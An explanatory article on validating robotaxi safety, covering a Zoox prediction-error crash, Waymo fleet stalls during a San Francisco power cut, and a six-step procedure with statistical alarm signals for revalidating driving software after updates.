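In April 2025, an empty Zoox robotaxi in Las Vegas approached a car that was creeping out of a driveway. The software predicted that the car would continue into the road, so the robotaxi slowed and steered right. The car stopped instead, and the two collided. Zoox suspended driverless trips, traced the crash to the wrong prediction, updated the software and recalled 270 vehicles. It said it had completed its own safety review before resuming the trips. A convincing review would include scenes that begin the same way, with the car stopping in some and pulling out in others. A repair tested only on cars that stop could leave the robotaxi not cautious enough when one pulls out.

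Some failures appear only when many cars meet the same problem at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, traffic lights went dark and Waymo's cars sent confirmation requests to remote staff from many junctions at the same time. The requests piled up, and cars stood still in the road. Wuhan has also had a mass stoppage of robotaxis. A simulation of one car would miss the San Francisco fault, because staff can answer a single request quickly. To find it, a team has to simulate the whole fleet with its staff and network, then remove something all the cars rely on, such as working traffic lights. Flooded streets and construction zones are another weak point, because the road no longer matches the map or the training data.

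The published rates cover only driving without a human at the wheel, so they also leave out injuries to test drivers. Of the 89 Waymo crashes that the institute thought someone might report, 25 happened while a test driver was supervising. A company that tests new software with test drivers on board should publish the crashes and miles from those tests separately.

### Revalidating after a software update

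Waymo keeps retraining its driving model, using its Critic's findings and feedback from riders and communities. After each update, the difficult part is deciding which old evidence still applies. A reasonable procedure has six steps.

1. List every claim in the safety case that depends on the changed part. A retrained planner affects nearly all claims about behaviour, even if the engineers wanted to change only how it treats school buses.
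2. Carry over evidence that doesn't depend on the change. Track measurements of the brakes remain valid if the hardware is the same, and so does a survey of where pedestrians step out. The proof of a hand-written speed rule also holds, provided that the perception system feeding it is unchanged. Past road miles are useful as a baseline, but they are not direct evidence about the new version.
3. Repeat the closed-loop tests, the estimate of rare failures on new scenes, the timing tests on the car's own computer, and the tests of the onboard validation layer with the new planner.
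4. Run the old and new versions on the same scenes, and examine the cases in which only the new one fails. Suppose the old version fails in 40 of 10,000 scenes and the new one in 30. If both fail in 18, the update has repaired 22 failures and introduced 12. One of those 12 might be a child whom the old version would have avoided.
5. Release the update to a small part of the fleet, with a limit on miles and a written rule for withdrawing it. The acceptance criteria should stay as they were before the results came in.
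6. Extend the release in stages, and keep the old version ready so that the fleet can return to it within hours.

Injury crashes are too rare to serve as the alarm in step 5. At 0.67 per million miles, a fleet would average 3.4 of them in 5 million miles. If the team withdraws an update after seven or more, it will withdraw about 5% of updates that leave the injury-crash rate unchanged, but it will catch only half of those that double it. With 20 million miles, a similar rule would catch about nine in ten of the updates that double the rate, but by then such an update would have caused about 13 extra injury crashes.

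Frequent events give an earlier warning than rare ones. If hard braking happens 20 times per million miles, 5 million miles should produce about 100 cases, and a doubling of that rate would be obvious within the first million. Other useful signals are interventions by the validation layer, requests for remote help, traffic violations, and contacts too light to injure anyone. In 41% of the crashes Waymo reports, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, every vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mph. Complaints are useful too. Riders have described sudden stops and wrong turns, according to *Robotaxis Aren't Always A Smooth Ride* (Hively, 2026).

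The team should divide each signal by the number of relevant situations, such as violations per thousand school buses encountered, because a rate per mile falls during school holidays when fewer school buses are on the road. It should also check periodically that the signals still correlate with injuries, since a new version may brake hard less often because it drives more smoothly or because it has stopped detecting pedestrians.
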